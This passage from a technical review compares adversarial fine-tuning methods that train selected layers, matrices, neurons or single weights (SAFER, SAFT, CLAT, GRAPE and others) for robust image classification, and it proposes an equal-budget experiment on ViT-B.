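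Selecting larger units can also save time and memory on real hardware, especially if the method uses them to reduce the attack's computation. The language-model defence of He and colleagues trains one small module and attacks a copy of the model with whole neurons removed. Compared with latent adversarial training of all weights, it cut the time per step by 12.7% to 31.8% and peak GPU memory by 56.6% to 73.8%, with some loss of robustness. Removing whole neurons shrinks the matrices, while zeroing scattered weights does not. But much of the memory saving probably comes from freezing the original model, which a scattered mask would also do.

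### SAFER and SAFT on the same networks

SAFER and SAFT share three networks, which makes a direct comparison tempting. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, in percent, with each paper's figure for full training before the arrow:

| Network | SAFER (whole layers) | SAFT (single weights) |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 49.06 → 53.51 | 41.16 → 41.61 |
| ViT-S | 46.37 → 50.12 | 40.53 → 38.47 |
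| Swin-B | 46.89 → 52.00 | 35.92 → 33.20 |

SAFER is 12 to 19 points ahead of SAFT, but the figures for full training already differ by 6 to 11 points. Gopal and colleagues also gave SAFER an adversarial warm-up, which SAFT lacks, as well as sharpness-aware minimization and a slightly smaller perturbation budget. These differences could explain the whole gap.

ResNet-50 is the only architecture tested with both CLAT and SAFT. On it, CLAT reached 59.54% accuracy under PGD and SAFT reached 49.32%, but CLAT also had an adversarial warm-up and used a different loss. None of these results shows whether tuning whole layers or single weights gives more robustness for the same number of trainable weights.

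### Why can SAFT keep a fixed selection?

CLAT loses its advantage if it keeps the same layers throughout tuning, whereas SAFT works with a fixed mask, but this contrast depends partly on what counts as success. Compared with full training under AutoAttack, CLAT's fixed layers did about as well as SAFT's fixed weights. CLAT's fixed selections came within half a point of full training, while SAFT, with the standard loss on CIFAR-10, ranged from half a point above it to 2.7 points below.

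The difference between CLAT and SAFT may still be real, because CLAT's loss directly reduces the weakness that made a layer score highly. Once the layer has improved, tuning it further may achieve little, and other layers become more critical. SAFT uses the ordinary adversarial loss, and tuning the same weights can keep reducing it even after their gradients have shrunk.

SAFT may also spread its selected weights over more layers, so that many parts of the network can adapt together. A fixed CLAT selection freezes about 95% of the layers, so they can't adjust to changes elsewhere. Restricting SAFT's mask to a few layers, while training the same number of weights, would test this explanation.

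Wang and colleagues call the fixed mask workable but not optimal. Most of the mask's drift happens in the first ten epochs, so updating it once, around epoch 10, might give most of the benefit of repeated selection.

### Selecting neurons

An intermediate choice is the neuron, which in a convolutional network means one channel of a layer's output. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks with Neuron Sensitivity*, measured how much an attack changes each neuron's output:

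$$\sigma_m = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{n_m}\,\|F_m(x) - F_m(x')\|_1\right]$$

Here F_m(x) is the output of neuron *m* for a clean image, x′ is the attacked image, and n_m is the number of values in the output. Their method picks the most sensitive 10% of neurons in each chosen layer and adds a term to the adversarial training loss that penalizes their sensitivity. CLAT later used a similar penalty for whole layers.

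The table gives results for VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, in percent:

| Neurons penalized | Clean accuracy | PGD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (adversarial training) | 85.1 | 37.4 |
| All | 85.2 | 37.9 |
| Random 10% | 83.5 | 35.5 |
| Most sensitive 10%, fixed | 86.0 | 39.6 |
| Most sensitive 10%, updated every epoch | 85.8 | 39.4 |

Penalizing only the most sensitive neurons worked better than penalizing all of them, and keeping the same selection worked as well as updating it. The comparison with all neurons may be unfair, however, because the penalty is a sum over neurons. Including ten times as many makes it much larger unless one also lowers its coefficient.

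Zhang and colleagues' method selects where to apply a penalty, not which weights to train. They froze VGG-16's first seven convolutional layers and trained the last six, which hold almost 90% of its convolutional weights. Their results support choosing neurons by score, but provide little evidence on whether training only those neurons would be enough.

They also shrank the outputs of the most sensitive 10% of neurons in a normally trained network. Clean accuracy collapsed when these outputs were at about 70% of their normal size, while shrinking the outputs of other neurons had little effect. The sensitive neurons are therefore also important for ordinary classification, as are SAFT's robustness-critical parameters.

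In early layers, the neurons most sensitive to a targeted attack are much the same whichever wrong answer the attack aims for, but in later layers they differ. A small selection might therefore cover many attacks in the early layers, while the later layers would need a larger one.

### Where does a tuned transformer change?

If robustness depends mainly on a few layers, selecting whole layers need not waste many trainable weights. In *What Makes VLMs Robust?*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this by replacing the modules of the standard image-text model CLIP, one after another from the input onwards, with those of FARE, an adversarially fine-tuned version.

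On Caltech256, replacing only the patch embedding raised accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255 from 0% to 55.0%. Replacing the attention part of the first block as well raised it to 80.7%, and further replacements added little. On Flowers102, which was not used in FARE's training, replacing more of the deeper layers lowered both clean and robust accuracy.

Nie and colleagues attribute this to two changes near the input. The patch embedding had become less responsive to fine detail, where much of the adversarial noise lies. The output of the first attention module barely depended on the image. Its outputs for a blank white image and for random photographs had a cosine similarity of 0.95, compared with 0.37 in standard CLIP.

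Even if a model's robustness is concentrated in a few modules, training only those modules might not produce it. Nie and colleagues partly tested this with R-Adapt, which freezes all the original weights, filters the image, and adds a fixed adjustment to the first block. They learned the adjustment from only 2,000 images. Averaged over 16 datasets, R-Adapt improved on FARE by 10.8% in clean accuracy and 4.4% in robustness.

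This is good evidence for a coarse but well-placed selection. It also suggests a possible weakness in SAFT, which searches only the matrices inside the blocks, so it can't select the patch embedding. However, adding a module to the patch embedding in FullLoRA improved robust accuracy by only about half a point, so the importance of this layer may depend on the model and the task.

In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) seem at first to reach the opposite conclusion about depth. They applied ViT-B's final classifier to the class token after each layer to see where the correct answer appeared. The fine-tuned model's probability for the correct class rose above the original model's in the middle to late layers.

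However, their "adversarial" images contained ordinary Gaussian blur or noise, not worst-case perturbations. Training on the strongest blur raised accuracy on new blurred images from 64.9% to 75.3%, but hardly changed accuracy on noisy ones. An effect that appears in late layers can also come from changes to weights in earlier layers, because each layer processes the output of the layers before it.

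Gao and colleagues also trained sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's internal values into a small number of active features. The similarity between the features of clean and corrupted images was almost the same before and after tuning. This suggests the model did not learn fundamentally new features, but the result does not show how many weights changed or which ones are worth training.

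### Does more trainable capacity help?

Wasted capacity matters most if extra capacity would improve robustness. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2021) tested whether it does in *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks* by varying the size of WRN-34-10, which has three stages of five blocks each. They tried every combination of one, three, five, seven or nine blocks per stage and adversarially trained all the weights of each of the 125 resulting networks on CIFAR-10.

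Networks with about 20 million weights differed by up to six points in accuracy under PGD-20, depending on how their blocks were divided among the stages. The best network, with nine blocks in the first stage, seven in the second and one in the last, reached 54.03% with 22.2 million weights. The standard network reached 51.43% with 46.2 million weights and ranked 45th. Adding blocks generally raised accuracy in the first two stages and lowered it in the last.

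Cutting the last stage to 40% of its usual width also raised robust accuracy, from 52.04% to 54.28%. When Huang and colleagues scaled this design up from 1.1 million to 17.1 million weights, accuracy rose from 50.90% to 54.99%, but quadrupling the size from there added only 0.36 points.

They attribute this to a trade-off in which a larger network can fit the attacked images better but can also amplify small changes in its input more. The advantage of their design was smaller under AutoAttack. On CIFAR-10, without extra data, it was between 0.2 and 1.6 points for VGG-11, DenseNet-121 and a large wide residual network.

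These results show that where a network has capacity can matter more than how much it has, which supports choosing layers carefully, as well as single weights. They do not show that the last stage should be frozen, because a frozen layer can still amplify an attack.

*GRAPE* (Ye, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) starts with a ResNet-18 whose blocks have a quarter of their usual internal width, then widens one block at a time during adversarial training. The new channels' output weights start at zero, so widening a block does not immediately change what the network computes.

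GRAPE chooses the next block with the score

$$u_l = \frac{r_l}{d_l}$$

where d_l is the block's internal width and r_l is the effective rank of its outputs on attacked images, roughly the number of independent directions in which they vary. For example, a block with an effective rank of 32 and 64 internal channels scores 0.5. The block with the highest score gets more channels.

Ye and colleagues emphasize a rise in PGD-20 accuracy from 51.70% to 56.94%. But GRAPE also adds a loss term that stabilizes training by smoothing the loss around the current weights, and the 51.70% baseline did not have this term. The fairer comparisons are in the same table of results:

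| Training | Weights relative to ResNet-18 | Clean accuracy (%) | PGD-20 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed network | 100% | 82.74 | 51.70 |
| Growth guided by the score | 74.8% | 82.82 | 53.28 |
| Fixed network, stabilized | 100% | 81.71 | 56.05 |
| Growth in a fixed order, stabilized | 100% | 82.51 | 56.52 |
| GRAPE (guided growth, stabilized) | 78.6% | 82.43 | 56.94 |

Stabilization accounts for 4.35 points of the 5.24-point gain (83%). Growing the network in a fixed order adds 0.47 points, and using the score adds 0.42. Each of these two smaller gains is about as large as the sampling error on 10,000 test images. Ye and colleagues did not use AutoAttack.

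Guided growth produced a network with 21% fewer weights and no loss of robustness, which suggests that ResNet-18 has more capacity than it needs. Growing a network could also shorten training, since each attack step takes less computation while the network is small. Ye and colleagues matched only the computation of the finished networks, so it is unknown how much training time growth would save.

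### An experiment to settle the question

A decisive experiment would give every selection unit the same number of trainable weights and the same starting model. ViT-B is convenient because its parts divide evenly. A budget of 4,718,592 weights, or 5.6% of the weights in its blocks, matches the table below exactly:

| Selection unit | Weights per unit | Units within the budget |
|---|---|---|
| Layer (the attention or feed-forward part of a block) | 2,359,296 or 4,718,592 | Two attention parts or one feed-forward part |
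| Matrix | 589,824 or 2,359,296 | Eight attention matrices or two feed-forward matrices |
| Row (or column, for W_down) | 768 | 6,144 |
| Single weight | 1 | 4,718,592 |

A rank-32 LoRA on all the block matrices has exactly the same number of trainable weights, so it would make a useful extra comparison.

For each unit, the experiment would select the set that captures the most adversarial gradient within the budget and compare it with a random set of the same size. It would test both a fixed selection and one that is redone every ten epochs. With full training as a reference, this makes 17 settings. All of them should use the same recipe, one with which full training reaches the 48% to 49% accuracy under AutoAttack that other groups have obtained. The patch embedding should train in every setting, since it has only 36,864 weights with four-pixel patches.

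Each setting needs its own learning rate and stopping point, and several random seeds. Huang and colleagues list the standard WRN-34-10 at both 51.43% and 52.04%, and one of their narrower networks at both 54.28% and 54.99%. These gaps suggest that repeated runs can differ by more than half a point. If the standard deviation between runs is 0.5 points, five seeds per setting could be enough to reliably detect differences of about 0.7 points.

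Trying four learning rates and then running five seeds in each of the 17 settings would require 153 runs. At the speed Wang and colleagues measured for SAFT, the runs would take about 31 days on one RTX 4090, or four days on eight, not counting the AutoAttack tests. The experiment should also record training time and peak memory, including what scoring and re-selection add.

If training whole layers worked less well than training single weights, the cause could be the score used to select them rather than the size of the unit. The budget allows only 78 choices of whole layers (12 single feed-forward parts and 66 pairs of attention parts), so one could train every choice, keeping the selection fixed during each run. If even the best choice did worse than the scattered weights, coarse selection would be the likely cause.

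Repeating the test with 589,824 weights would be harder on the coarse methods, because this budget is enough for one attention matrix or 768 rows, but not for a whole layer. If tuning single weights stayed close to full training under AutoAttack while tuning the best matrix did much worse, the capacity wasted by coarse selection would matter for robustness. If the two stayed within about 0.7 points of each other at both budgets, whole matrices would be the better choice, because freezing the rest also saves activation memory.
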